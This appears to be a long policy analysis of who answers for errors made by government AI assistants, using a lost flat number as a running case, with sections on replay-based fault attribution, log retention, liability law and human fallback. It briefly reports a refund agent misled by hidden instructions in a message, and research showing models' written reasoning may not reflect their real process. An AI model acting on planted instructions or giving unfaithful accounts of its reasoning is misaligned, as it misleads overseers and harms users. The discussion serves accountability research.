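At least six parties had some part in his address change. GOV.UK Chat, which only answers questions, already involves five of them.

| Party | What it controls | In GOV.UK Chat | How it could lose a flat number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the guidance | The pages the assistant draws on | Departments that publish on GOV.UK | A page asks only for a building number and street |
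| Team that runs the assistant | Instructions, checks and screens | GDS | The confirmation screen hides the gap |
| Model supplier | The language model | Anthropic | The model drops a detail the user gave |
| Cloud host | Computers and connections | Amazon | A connection fails partway through an update |
| Register's owner | The record, and how other software updates it | None yet | The register has no clear place for a flat number |
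| Citizen | The request and the approval | The user | He forgets to type it |

One company can have several roles. According to DSIT's transparency record, Amazon both hosted the pilot system and supplied Titan, the model that converts questions and pages into numbers for the search. If the assistant misses the right page, the cause could be Titan, the way GDS split the page into passages, or the department's wording. Anthropic can't look into a complaint by itself, because under DSIT's privacy notice it has no access to the conversations.

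### Many hands and the nearest human

The political theorist Dennis Thompson first wrote about the problem of many hands, where each contributor can blame another, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), he rejects two popular solutions. The first is for a leader to "take responsibility", but the leader usually suffers few consequences, and the search for the cause often stops there. The second is to blame only the organisation, which treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent.

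Thompson thinks investigators can trace responsibility to individual officials more often than they usually try to. An official is responsible for a result if she helped cause it and did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. Ignorance is a weak excuse for a common fault that any competent official would expect, and software mishandling flat numbers is surely such a fault.

Thompson's main example of a failed inquiry is the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which chose not to assign individual blame. Its report stated that information "was not shared", so anyone who wanted to redesign the system couldn't tell whose job to change. Thompson wants investigators to separate personal mistakes from defects in the organisation's structure, and then appoint particular people to monitor and correct that structure. He admits that this solution to the problem of many hands adds more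 hands, though with more precise duties.

When nobody traces an error to the body responsible, someone else gets the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that this tends to be the nearest human, even one with little control over the system. The operator of an automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

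Elish's first case is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the coolant level, and the indirect reading used in its place was wrong. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters that clogged that morning. Two famous accidents, this one and an airliner crash, can show how misplaced blame arises but not how often it does.

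In the address case, the person closest to the error is the tenant, who pressed "confirm". GOV.UK Chat's terms already make users responsible for checking its answers, and a department could easily extend that approach to transactions. The next closest is the member of staff who last handled the case. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, interviewed 17 people about AI in British public services, particularly for children with special educational needs. They described a "liability mismatch" between those who are formally responsible for overseeing AI and those with the power or skill to do anything about it. In one near miss, a social worker noticed that Microsoft's Copilot had summarised an assessment wrongly. If she had not read the summary closely, someone might have received the wrong care plan, and the first inquiry would probably have questioned her.

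The person closest to the error is sometimes to blame. If the tenant typed "Flat 8", the error is his. But he will have approved the transaction in almost every case, so his approval doesn't show whether he caused the error.

### A procedure for attribution

A better method is to reconstruct the transaction and test what would have prevented the harm:

1. Fix what happened: the tenant's words, the request the software sent, the screen he approved, and the record before and after.
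2. Replay the conversation with the same model version, instructions and documents, using a copy of the register.
3. Change one component at a time and replay again.
4. Name the earliest failure whose correction would have prevented the harm.

Researchers who study AI agents use much the same test. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines failure attribution as finding the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. *DeFA* (2026) also requires that a correct alternative was feasible at that step and that choosing it would have turned failure into success.

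Replays provide evidence that neither a person nor a language model can get from reading the transcript. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that a completed transcript can't separate what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. It cites an earlier study in which poor checking, one of the study's categories of failure, also appeared often in runs that succeeded. Language models have also done poorly at finding errors in transcripts. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites a best result of only about 14% for models asked to pick the decisive step on a standard benchmark, though that figure comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) and current models should do better.

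In the address case, a reader of the transcript would probably blame the language model. The tenant gave a flat number, and the model's request left it out. Suppose an investigator replays the conversation 20 times under each of several conditions, with these invented results:

| What the investigator changes | Runs that lose the flat number | Party under test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 of 20 | None |
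| Rewrites the guidance on moving home | 15 of 20 | Author of the guidance |
| Uses a newer language model | 9 of 20 | Model supplier |
| Corrects the description of the flat-number field | 0 of 20 | Register's owner |

The register's owner had described the field to outside software as "unit (business premises)". The model took that literally and left the field empty. The register's own web form labels the field "Flat", so people who use the form don't have this problem. Shah gives a similar example of a customer service agent that wrongly pays a refund. The error appears to be in the step that issues the refund, but the agent had decided to pay it one step earlier, after reading a message with hidden instructions.

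The investigator needs many replays because the results vary by chance. The unchanged system kept the flat number in four runs out of 20. Someone who rewrote the guidance page and replayed once would have had about a one in five chance of seeing the right address and blaming the page.

The newer model lost the flat number less often, but this result is harder to interpret because almost any component would look faulty compared with a good enough replacement. The replays identify causes, but deciding which of them is a fault also requires a standard for what each party should have done. If a model follows a misleading description, its supplier has a decent defence, but the owner who published the description doesn't.

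The investigator also has to examine the confirmation screen, which showed a friendly summary, "your new flat on Station Road", instead of the exact request. The tenant's decision can't be rerun, so the investigator has to estimate whether he would have noticed the problem if the screen had shown the exact request, perhaps from how often other users correct an address. If he would have, correcting either the misleading description or the vague screen would have prevented the harm.

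If the investigator tests the two errors separately, each looks fully responsible, and the shares add up to 200%. Shah resolves this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of correction. If the register's owner corrects the description first, the harm disappears and the better screen adds nothing. If the assistant's team improves the screen first, correcting the description adds nothing, so each error's average share is half. In a simulated test where Shah had built in two jointly necessary errors, the method gave them almost equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45.

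The rule of naming the earliest failure would identify the register's owner. The rule is sensible for deciding what to repair first, because correcting the description also protects people who use other assistants. But using it to share the cost would always favour the bodies that acted later. Shah's own method identifies the latest step at which a new decision could still have rescued the run, which here would be the confirmation screen. A useful finding would report both the failure that started the error and the last missed chance to stop it.

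### When a replay can't settle the question

A replay may not reproduce the original conversation even if nothing has changed. According to Shah, a supplier's hosted model can give different answers to the same input because its arithmetic depends slightly on how the server groups requests. Developers used to reduce this variation with a setting called temperature, but Anthropic removed it from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, according to the company's *Model deprecations* page. An investigator can report that the system loses the flat number in 80% of replays, but can rarely show that the error was inevitable in the original conversation.

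Replays can also agree with each other and still differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system that used no language model and whose tools failed at random, then ran identical copies from each one. The copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had omitted the system's position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring it made every copy match the original. The final results never differed, so an investigator who compared only outcomes would have missed the problem. A department should therefore compare its unchanged replays with the logged original, step by step, before it changes anything.

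The department may also no longer be able to use the model. DSIT's record lists the exact version behind the GOV.UK Chat pilot, a release of Claude Sonnet 4 dated 14 May 2025. Anthropic withdrew it from its own platforms on 15 June 2026, 62 days after announcing the date. It may have lasted longer for GDS, which used it through Amazon's Bedrock service, because Bedrock has its own retirement schedule. Anthropic has promised to preserve the underlying files of its old models and hopes to make them available again one day. A department investigating a complaint needs a right to run the old version by a fixed date.

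A model's own explanation of its error is weak evidence of the cause. The model will give a plausible account, but it generates that account separately from the original output. The reasoning that many models write before they answer is somewhat better evidence, although *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that it may not reflect the underlying process either. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how researchers test this by cutting the written reasoning short, inserting mistakes or rewording it. If the answer stays the same when the reasoning changes, the reasoning probably didn't produce it. One study that *Lie to Me* reviews found that models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than others, but it tested only one kind of hint. Investigators should use written reasoning as a lead and check it with a replay.

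### What the log must hold

Most of the procedure depends on records that someone has to start keeping before anything goes wrong.

| What the log should hold | What an investigator can establish from it | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| The person's exact words, and any audio | Whether he gave the flat number | Assistant's team |
| The passages the model received, as they stood | Whether the guidance was wrong that day | Assistant's team |
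| The model version, settings and instructions | Which system to replay | Assistant's team |
| The available functions and their field descriptions | Whether a field was misleading | Register's owner |
| The exact screen and the person's response | What he approved | Assistant's team |
| The request, the reply, and the record before and after | What changed | Register's owner |
| One reference number in every system | That these entries belong together | All of them |

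The reference number is the easiest item to provide and possibly the most useful. Without it, somebody has to match the conversation held by the assistant's team to the altered record held by the register's owner by guessing from the times.

GOV.UK Chat's log meets part of this standard. DSIT stores each question and answer, with details of the individual model responses. The transparency record doesn't list the retrieved passages among the stored items, and the search database changes whenever a department publishes or updates a page. Someone who reruns a June question in December could therefore get an answer based on December's guidance. The Government Digital Service already reviews logs and failure cases to improve the assistant, so it has staff who know how to read them.

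### How long the evidence lasts

Which? reports that GOV.UK Chat users can see their conversations for 90 days and that GDS keeps the logs for 12 months, separately from the identities in One Login, the government's sign-in system. Tax disputes last much longer than either period. Suppose a woman asks the assistant whether she has to declare some income she received in May 2026, and it wrongly answers no.

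| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | She asks the question |
| 30 August 2026 | The conversation leaves her visible history |
| 1 June 2027 | GDS's 12-month retention period ends |
| 31 January 2028 | Her online tax return is due |
| 31 January 2029 | HMRC's last chance to open a routine enquiry, if she files on time |
| 5 April 2031 | Ordinary time limit for HMRC to assess more tax |
| 5 April 2033 | Time limit if she was careless |

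The log disappears eight months before her return is due. The last row is the most awkward, because the log would be her best evidence that she took care, and HMRC has six years to argue that she was careless. It has 20 years if it thinks she understated her income deliberately.

The deadline for a complaint can also fall after the evidence has gone. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about British government departments, normally expects people to complain within 12 months of becoming aware of the problem. Someone who learns of the error in 2031 could still complain in time, about four years after the evidence had gone.

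Keeping every conversation for 20 years would be a bad way to make errors traceable. People ask government assistants about debts, illness, immigration and violent partners, often before they have decided whether to tell any official. Hackers would target such an archive, other departments would be tempted to use it, and people who knew about it would ask fewer questions. British data protection law also bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

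Storing the logs apart from identities protects people, but it can make it harder for them to prove what happened. The separation isn't complete, because under the October 2025 privacy notice a code links a signed-in user's conversations so that the app can show her a history. If she clears that history, the conversations stay on the server for the rest of the 12 months. GDS could probably find them if she asked in time, but she would have to know they still existed.

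Blank and Osofsky propose letting people download the whole exchange, which would give her most of the proof with little loss of privacy. To make the download a reliable receipt, the assistant could add the model version, the text of the pages it used, and a digital signature that reveals any later alteration. GDS could then delete its own copy on schedule. The receipt has to be optional, because a saved conversation is dangerous for someone who shares a phone with an abuser. It also helps only people who think to save it, so the assistant should offer it whenever it answers a question about tax or eligibility.

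Departments should treat the logs of completed transactions differently and keep them for as long as anyone can challenge the transaction. The register already identifies the tenant, so keeping these logs gives the state less new information. Departments should also stop the deletion of any log as soon as a complaint arrives.

### Australia's named official

On 4 June 2026, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) published an addendum on agentic AI to the government's AI technical standard. The addendum addresses the problem of many hands by requiring agencies to assign a human to be accountable for the decisions that result from an agent, even when the agent acts by itself over many steps. The DTA suggests that agencies also define who is accountable for data that passes to and from outside systems, and keep records that let a reviewer trace an outcome back to the agent's actions.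 These details are suggestions under a mandatory heading, so agencies could comply in very different ways.

The rule rightly prevents an agency from holding the software responsible, but it could also create a crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for errors she had little power to prevent. Suppose an agency names a mid-level manager as the accountable human for a million automated address changes a year. She can't read them all, and if the register belongs to another agency, she can't correct its field description either. The DTA partly anticipates this by expecting authorised staff to be able to monitor, pause and stop a system, but pausing the assistant would be a drastic response to a badly labelled field.

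She is better seen as one of Thompson's overseers. She would answer for whether the system had a clear confirmation screen, a usable log and a contact at the other agency, and for how quickly she acted once errors appeared. She shouldn't have to answer for each wrong address as if she had typed it.

The addendum also suggests that agencies can explain an agent's decisions by documenting the model's written reasoning, for instance by prompting it to think step by step. That text belongs in the log, but given the research on faithfulness, an agency shouldn't present it to a citizen or a tribunal as the reason for what happened.

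### One body answers now, and the parties settle the cost later

The tenant can't learn whom to contact from an internal assignment of responsibility, even a perfect one. Tracing the error may take months, and he has neither the logs nor the means to replay the transaction. Who must answer to the citizen should therefore be settled before the assistant launches, leaving the investigation to determine who finally bears the cost. Complaints systems often treat these as a single question.

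The body that runs the assistant is the best candidate to respond first, because the tenant knows its name and it has the record of the conversation. It should explain what happened, get the record corrected and arrange any compensation, whichever party is at fault. The White House's design studio takes nearly the opposite position by disclaiming responsibility for the functions people reach through America.gov. *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes* (Sill, 2026), a commentary for the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, calls for enforceable accountability for agencies' use of AI, whether the AI is their own or a vendor's.

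One reasonable objection is that the assistant's team can't correct someone else's register. It therefore needs an agreement with the register's owner, including a deadline for corrections, before it connects the assistant to the register. A more serious objection is that the team itself could become a crumple zone. If it always apologises and pays, the owner has little reason to fix the field. So the second question still matters, and the owner should have to refund its share once the replays are complete. In Britain the refund would often be a transfer between budgets, because GDS and most central departments are part of the Crown and can't sensibly sue one another.

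Software contracts commonly cap a supplier's liability. Suppose a contractor's mistake costs 2,000 tenants £150 each, £300,000 in total, and its contract caps liability at £100,000. If the tenants' compensation depended on what the government could recover, they would have to wait for the dispute to end and would then get back only a third of their losses. If one body has to compensate them first and pursue the contractor afterwards, they get the full £300,000 and the government bears the £200,000 above the cap. That is fair, since the government negotiated the cap and the tenants have never seen it.

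Public bodies sometimes have little power to negotiate. Participants told Lyu and colleagues that councils were "at the mercy of vendors" and couldn't count on prompt changes to a product. Microsoft has won more than £1 billion in contracts since 2018, almost three times as much as the next supplier. Small councils would do better with standard terms negotiated nationally. These should cover evidence as well as money: access to a retired model for as long as the logs last, notice before a supplier changes a version, and a deadline for the supplier to help with an investigation.

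The European Union's new product liability rules are the most important change in this area, but they will help fewer people than advertised. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes software a product, explicitly including AI systems, and treats its developer as a manufacturer. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The law firm Reed Smith notes that companies can't exclude or limit this liability by contract. The cap in the example would therefore offer no protection against an injured person's claim.

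The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) takes from a correction to the official text. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update can bring a product under the new rules, so an older assistant may be covered later. Replacing its language model might well count. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. The directive does not apply in Britain, where the law is unchanged while the Law Commission consults on reform, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Product Liability Reform*.

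Most losses from a government assistant fall outside the directive. As the European Parliament summarises it, compensation covers only death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. A purely financial loss doesn't qualify by itself, so the tenant's extra £150 wouldn't count even if he lived in Germany, and neither would a missed benefit or a tax penalty. He could argue that the assistant corrupted his data, but the altered entry is in an official register, and he has no data loss to claim for if the office corrects it free of charge. A claim over a wrong answer is also doubtful, because the European Parliament and Council state that information is not a product.

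Physical harm is different. If the assistant sends the incomplete address to his hospital, the letter about his operation goes astray, and his condition worsens, he could claim for personal injury against the company that built the assistant, or perhaps against the maker of a defective component. The directive expressly covers products made for publicly funded services, so the company couldn't escape liability because a ministry provided the assistant for free. If the ministry wrote the software itself, its position is less clear, because the rules apply only to commercial activity.

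The directive also has sensible rules for errors that are hard to trace. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence in a form that people can understand. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage. Where several companies are liable for the same harm, the injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them, and that company can then pursue the others. A government could handle the tenant's £150 the same way, with one body paying the tenant in full and then pursuing the others, before any court or directive requires it.

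## Reaching a human who can fix the problem

The tenant whose flat number disappeared wants someone to put "Flat 3" back in the licence register before another court letter goes astray, and he may not care which component lost it. Human fallback is the route from an assistant to a member of staff who can correct the problem. A department with a well-staffed helpline still has no working fallback if the people who answer can't change the record.

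The route has five parts, and each can fail separately.

| Part | What the tenant needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Something prompts the assistant to offer a person | The software reports success, so nothing does |
| Handoff | A member of staff takes over the conversation | The chat ends and he joins a telephone queue |
| Context | Staff see what he typed, what he approved and what the software sent | He has to explain everything again |
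| Power | Staff can correct the register | Staff can only read out what it shows |
| Another route | He can get help without using the assistant | The only way to staff is through the assistant |

### When the assistant should hand over

A user's request is the most reliable trigger for a transfer to a human, because it doesn't depend on software detecting a problem. Callers to the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, can say "agent" to its telephone bot. But in a letter released in July 2025, which GovExec (2025) describes, US senators cited news reports that the bot wasn't putting callers through.

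Users of Charlie, the Canadian tax agency's chatbot, frequently asked for a live agent after trying it, according to internal records cited in the Western Standard. Many had expected it to resolve their problems, not just point them to information. Some wanted to know whether the agency had received their tax return, which they couldn't learn from general guidance. Others needed to recover an account access code, so they may have had no other way to get into their accounts.

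Low confidence is a weaker trigger for sending a conversation to staff. A system can do this when its confidence score falls below a set level, but in the tenant's case every component reported success. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which describes an exploratory experiment with one model and one task, points out that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on the reviewers' competence. The experiment's routing scores weren't a validated measure of confidence in the final answer.

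Distress is also hard to detect, because someone whose payments have stopped may write calmly while someone else swears at a typing error. Kristen Dama, a lawyer at a Philadelphia legal aid group, says in AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* that many of her clients have mental health or cognitive problems and need a trained person to help them explain what they want. An assistant that waited for angry words before offering a person would miss these clients. It would do better to offer one to everyone who reports a problem such as a missing payment.

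The assistant should hand over to a human before some high-stakes acts, such as withdrawing a benefit claim, even if nobody asks. A fixed list of such acts isn't enough, because even a routine address change can have serious consequences for a few people.

### Passing on the conversation

Atlanta residents have described using a government chatbot that didn't hand them over to a person. *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines the city's chatbot for 311, the number many American cities use for potholes and other non-emergencies. The researchers analysed 144 survey comments and interviewed 16 people. One resident asked about a business licence, got a link to general information and phoned 311 instead, which the researchers call a "double step". Another wanted to talk to a live agent inside the chat "when it starts going wonky".

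Most of the people interviewed were unusually interested in civic matters. That chatbot matched keywords, and a modern assistant should understand requests much better. But a better language model doesn't connect anyone to staff, and people who have to start again by phone may still lose their place and have to repeat their story.

The employee who takes over should receive the tenant's exact words, the screen he approved, the request the software sent and the transaction's reference number. A summary by the language model is quicker to read but could hide the missing flat number from the employee, as it did from the tenant.

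Companies already sell software that can do this. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* reports that employees using Salesforce's product open the same console the AI used, and that a Genesys agent can pass on the full history. A government has to be more careful, because people tell assistants things they haven't decided to tell a department. The assistant could show the tenant the conversation before the handoff and let him choose which parts to share.

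### Staff who can only repeat the screen

Suppose the tenant reaches an employee in two minutes. She opens the register and correctly tells him that it shows "41 Station Road" and that he approved the change. But she can't edit the register, which belongs to another agency, and she has no contact there. She suggests that he try the assistant again.

A department's call statistics may record a call as excellent even if the caller's problem remains unfixed. To help the caller, the staff member needs time, and either permission to correct the register or a named colleague who has that permission and must reply by a deadline. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists authority as one condition for real oversight, and specifies that overruling the system must not harm the careers of staff whose employer measures how many cases they handle.

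Staff with all of this can still make mistakes. When a beneficiary reports that a regular payment hasn't come, an SSA employee can issue a "critical payment". *Employees Did Not Accurately Process 38 Percent of Critical Payments* (2026), by SSA's Office of the Inspector General, found that staff processed about 44,000 of these accurately and about 27,000 inaccurately in fiscal year 2023. A department therefore has to check the corrected record as well as the original transaction.

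### People who can't use the assistant

Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old Alaskan, needed to give SSA her new bank details, and her payments stopped while she tried. AARP reports that she couldn't reach a person at her local office or on the national number. She says a callback she requested never came. The website didn't recognise her middle initial and locked her out. The field office in Anchorage was a flight or a six-hour ferry trip away. A US senator's office finally resolved the problem. Few people will think to ask a senator, so this is a poor substitute for a procedure.

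Her case shows why the other route has to be independent of the first, though it doesn't show that the bot was at fault. A person locked out of an account can't use a helpline that requires a login, and someone who can't speak clearly can't explain a problem to a telephone bot. The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund interviewed 52 lawyers and disability specialists about SSA's services. According to Inquisitr's summary of the findings in *Social Security Wait Times Have Doubled* (2026), callers must tell the automated system why they're calling before they can reach a human, and it often misinterprets them. An SSA spokesperson called the research biased.

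Some people get help from someone they know. One Atlanta resident submits 311 reports for neighbours who text her because they use less technology. Others could use the assistant but would rather not. IDM's *AI Chatbots Must Earn Citizen Trust* reports a ten-country survey by the research firm Gartner, in which only 2% of people made a chatbot their first choice for dealing with government. A quarter of those who had used one were unwilling, or only slightly willing, to use one again.

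### Diia's support service

Ukraine reports some of the highest figures for AI handling enquiries without staff. UNN's *AI consultant processed 90% of requests in Diia without operator involvement* quotes Diia's claim that its AI consultant helps with 90% of user enquiries and has resolved a million conversations by itself. The consultant is a support tool, separate from the Diia.AI assistant that issues certificates.

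A user writes to support through Telegram, Viber or Facebook Messenger, picks a topic from a menu and types a question. The AI answers first. If the question is unclear, it asks for more detail, and if the question is still unclear, it transfers the conversation to an operator. At the end, it asks whether the question has been resolved, which would be a good time to offer a person. According to both UNN and the ministry, however, the software determines when to transfer the conversation.

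Earlier figures show how much depends on the denominator. Fedorov, in *How AI Now Handles 52% of Inquiries in Diia*, gave a breakdown for June 2025, when he was the minister responsible:

| What happened to the request | Number | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Button menus dealt with it | 198,164 | 79% |
| The AI resolved it | 27,800 | 11% |
| An operator had to deal with it | 25,663 | 10% |
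| Total | 251,627 | 100% |

The 52% in Fedorov's title is the AI's share of the 53,463 requests that got past the button menus. The AI resolved 11% of all requests in its first month, but together with the menus it already kept 90% away from operators. If the later 90% figure counts only requests that would otherwise have gone to an operator, the AI has improved greatly from 52%. The operators' share has hardly changed if the figure also includes requests handled by the menus. UNN attributes the whole 90% to the AI, which favours the first reading, but doesn't give a breakdown.

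Someone who asks for a person because the AI misunderstood could receive another AI answer, based on similar material and approved by a human. Fedorov describes a second tool that drafts replies for operators, who can edit them or send them as they are. In a few weeks in May, staff used it 7,993 times, for 16% of the enquiries they handled. One advantage of the arrangement is that the people who train the consultant are former support staff who know the services, so they can recognise a wrong answer and correct the knowledge base. Fedorov's account is about answering questions, however, and doesn't show whether an operator can correct a wrong certificate.

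### Social Security's telephone bot

SSA's AI telephone bot, introduced in April 2025, could answer 74 frequently asked questions. The agency's inspector general examined the phone line in *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren. All automated services, including older ones such as ordering a replacement Medicare card, handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in fiscal 2025, up from about 300,000 the year before.

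The auditors found that SSA's published figures were accurate and its service had improved, but they also showed that the figures reveal little about how long it takes to reach a person. SSA's main measure, the average speed of answer, was 15.9 minutes for the year, but it counts anyone who immediately accepts a callback as having waited zero minutes. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) reports that callers who stayed on hold waited an average of 59 minutes, and those who took a callback waited an average of an hour and 51 minutes.

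Staff answered 9.3 million callers who stayed on hold and called back 23.8 million others. Weighting the two averages by these numbers gives a typical wait of about 96 minutes to speak to an employee, six times the published figure. SSA has a reason to separate the two kinds of wait, since waiting for a callback is less unpleasant than spending an hour on hold. But someone whose payments have stopped still has to wait for the callback, and if staff haven't made it by the end of the day, SSA cancels it and the caller has to start again.

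SSA counted 68 million calls as served, and another 25 million ended without any service. Automation alone served roughly half of the 68 million. Nobody knows how many of the callers served by automation alone got what they needed, because SSA's post-call survey goes only to people who spoke to an employee. Of those who answered the survey, 87% said that SSA had resolved their issue on first contact. Nextgov reported that nearly 4 million people hung up on the automated system before getting help between May and September. Dama told AARP that the bot had improved dramatically since its launch, but that it cut off some of her clients after wrongly treating their question as answered.

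SSA has since reported better results. Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) gives an average speed of answer of 5.6 minutes, with automation and call routing handling 40% of calls. The improvement isn't due to the bot alone. In July 2025 SSA began assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to the phones, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July. Foster reports in *Social Security had about 25 million abandoned calls* that the agency moved nearly 2,600 employees to support the line in fiscal 2026. The auditors didn't examine what happened to the work those employees left behind.

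### Why the containment rate misleads

The containment rate is the share of conversations that end without reaching a member of staff. Departments like it because it is easy to measure and seems to show how much work the assistant saves. But a person who gives up counts the same as a person who gets what they need.

Suppose 1,000 people contact an assistant. It helps 600, another 250 give up and 150 reach staff, so the containment rate is 85%. The department then moves the "speak to a person" button to a second menu, and 50 more people give up instead of reaching staff. The rate rises to 90%, although the assistant hasn't helped any more people. The tenant's first conversation would also count as contained, because he left believing the government had his address.

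A government official told Zhou and colleagues that once a deadline passes, Atlanta's system automatically closes cases reported through the chatbot, even if nobody has done the work. A manager who looked only at closed cases would wrongly conclude that the work was always done on time.

Three other measures would tell a department much more:

- **Time to a person with power to act.** The clock starts when someone first asks for help and stops when an employee who can change the record takes up the case. It includes time spent waiting for a callback, and the department also reports how many people gave up.
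- **Repeat contacts.** This is the share of people who come back about the same problem within, say, 30 days, through any channel. A tenant who leaves the chat and phones the next morning counts as a repeat, not as a success and a new enquiry.
- **Share of errors corrected.** The department estimates the total number of errors from a random sample of transactions, then works out how many it has put right.

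The last measure gives the most sobering results. The earlier illustration of how a request becomes an official act had 2,340 wrong transactions per 100,000. If people report half of them and staff correct 62% of those (the rate at which SSA employees accurately processed critical payments), about 725 people get a correct record. A department that counted only reported errors would put its correction rate at 62%, although it would have corrected only 31% of all errors.

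*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against judging an objection process by how many cases it receives, because people may not know about the process or may fear the consequences of using it. It recommends also tracking how often the same error recurs. In the tenant's case, that would mean counting how many other people lose their flat number after staff have restored his.

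### How many staff a fallback needs

Suppose the assistant completes 100,000 transactions a month, of which 2,340 are wrong. If people report half of the errors, staff have 1,170 cases to fix. Reading the log, correcting the register and confirming the result with the person takes 25 minutes per case, or 487.5 hours a month in total. If an employee has only 100 hours a month for such cases after leave, training and other duties, the department needs five people.

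The result depends heavily on how many errors the confirmation screen stops and how many people complain.

| Assumption | Wrong transactions | Reported | Hours a month | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original illustration | 2,340 | Half | 490 | 5 |
| The screen can reveal only early errors | 4,070 | Half | 850 | 9 |
| Nobody reads the screen | 5,850 | Half | 1,220 | 13 |
| Original illustration, but everyone reports | 2,340 | All | 975 | 10 |

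Five people would not be enough in practice, although they could handle the monthly total of cases. They would be busy 97.5% of the time, so a few long cases in a row would create a backlog that they could hardly ever clear. If cases arrive at random and everyone works the same hours, a standard queueing formula gives a long-run average wait of about three hours with five people and about 12 minutes with six.

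Errors with a shared cause arrive in clusters. If a faulty update quadrupled the error rate for one week, staff would receive almost 880 extra reports and need about 15 more people to handle them. The best response to such a surge is to find all the affected records and correct them together. Frontline staff therefore need a way to alert the team that runs the assistant when they see the same mistake for the third time in a morning.

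### When AI agents send the complaints

Citizens' own AI tools could add to this workload by making it easier to complain, appeal and chase a reply. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines "agentic flooding" as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a service. From 2,288 services in 12 countries that might have been affected, the paper identifies 84 cases in which an official or another credible source attributed the surge to AI.

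In 87% of the cases, people were using language models to produce sophisticated text with little effort and handled the rest of the process themselves. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. Some letters they received ran to more than 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues don't claim to have proved that AI caused these surges, and a few began before ChatGPT's release. They describe the strain so far as moderate.

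The effect on a fallback service could be larger, because agents can also wait on hold and make follow-up calls without tiring. If they got every wrong transaction reported, the repair team would need to grow from five people to ten. If they also queried 2% of the correct transactions, and each query took ten minutes, the team would need 13.

Yet about 60% of the extra work would come from people who already had an error but hadn't reported it. The department would see a surge in reports, but the fallback would be working for those people for the first time. So a department shouldn't treat a rise in reports as abuse until it has checked how many are correct.

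The quickest way to stop a surge is to make contact harder, for example through fees, limits on requests or compulsory appointments. Governments took such measures in 14 of the 84 cases. Schmitz and colleagues expect them to work, but warn that they tend to deter poorer people and those with weaker digital skills. In 21 cases, governments introduced their own AI tools, mostly to help with a single step.

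Schmitz and colleagues would prefer governments to prepare, partly by adding digital identity checks to the most exposed services so that they can limit requests per person. That is sensible for most services, but the only helpline for people who can't log in shouldn't require the same check, because Dolores Taylor would have failed it. A short form for reporting errors, with the transaction's reference number and a box for what is wrong, would do less harm. It would also let software group identical reports, so that one employee could deal with 200 missing flat numbers.

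### Whether staff overrule the machine

A person who has the power to correct an error may still fail to do so. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. The people overseeing an algorithm defer to it when it is wrong and sometimes overrule it when it is right. Some policies also provide a review only if the affected person asks for one. Green thinks human oversight policies give false reassurance about bad systems and shift the blame to frontline staff.

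Studies have found evidence of both kinds of mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they wouldn't have made themselves, and a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Other recent studies in the review also report that people often override AI. But in a trial with real judges, those who received recommendations from a risk-scoring tool followed them 70% of the time.

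These percentages alone don't measure deference, because a judge who follows a recommendation may agree with it. Judges may also be wrong to overrule one. The review cites one study in which some judges did better than the algorithm, and another in which departures from its advice may have reflected racial bias. It also describes a survey of the research that rated the evidence as weak, because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

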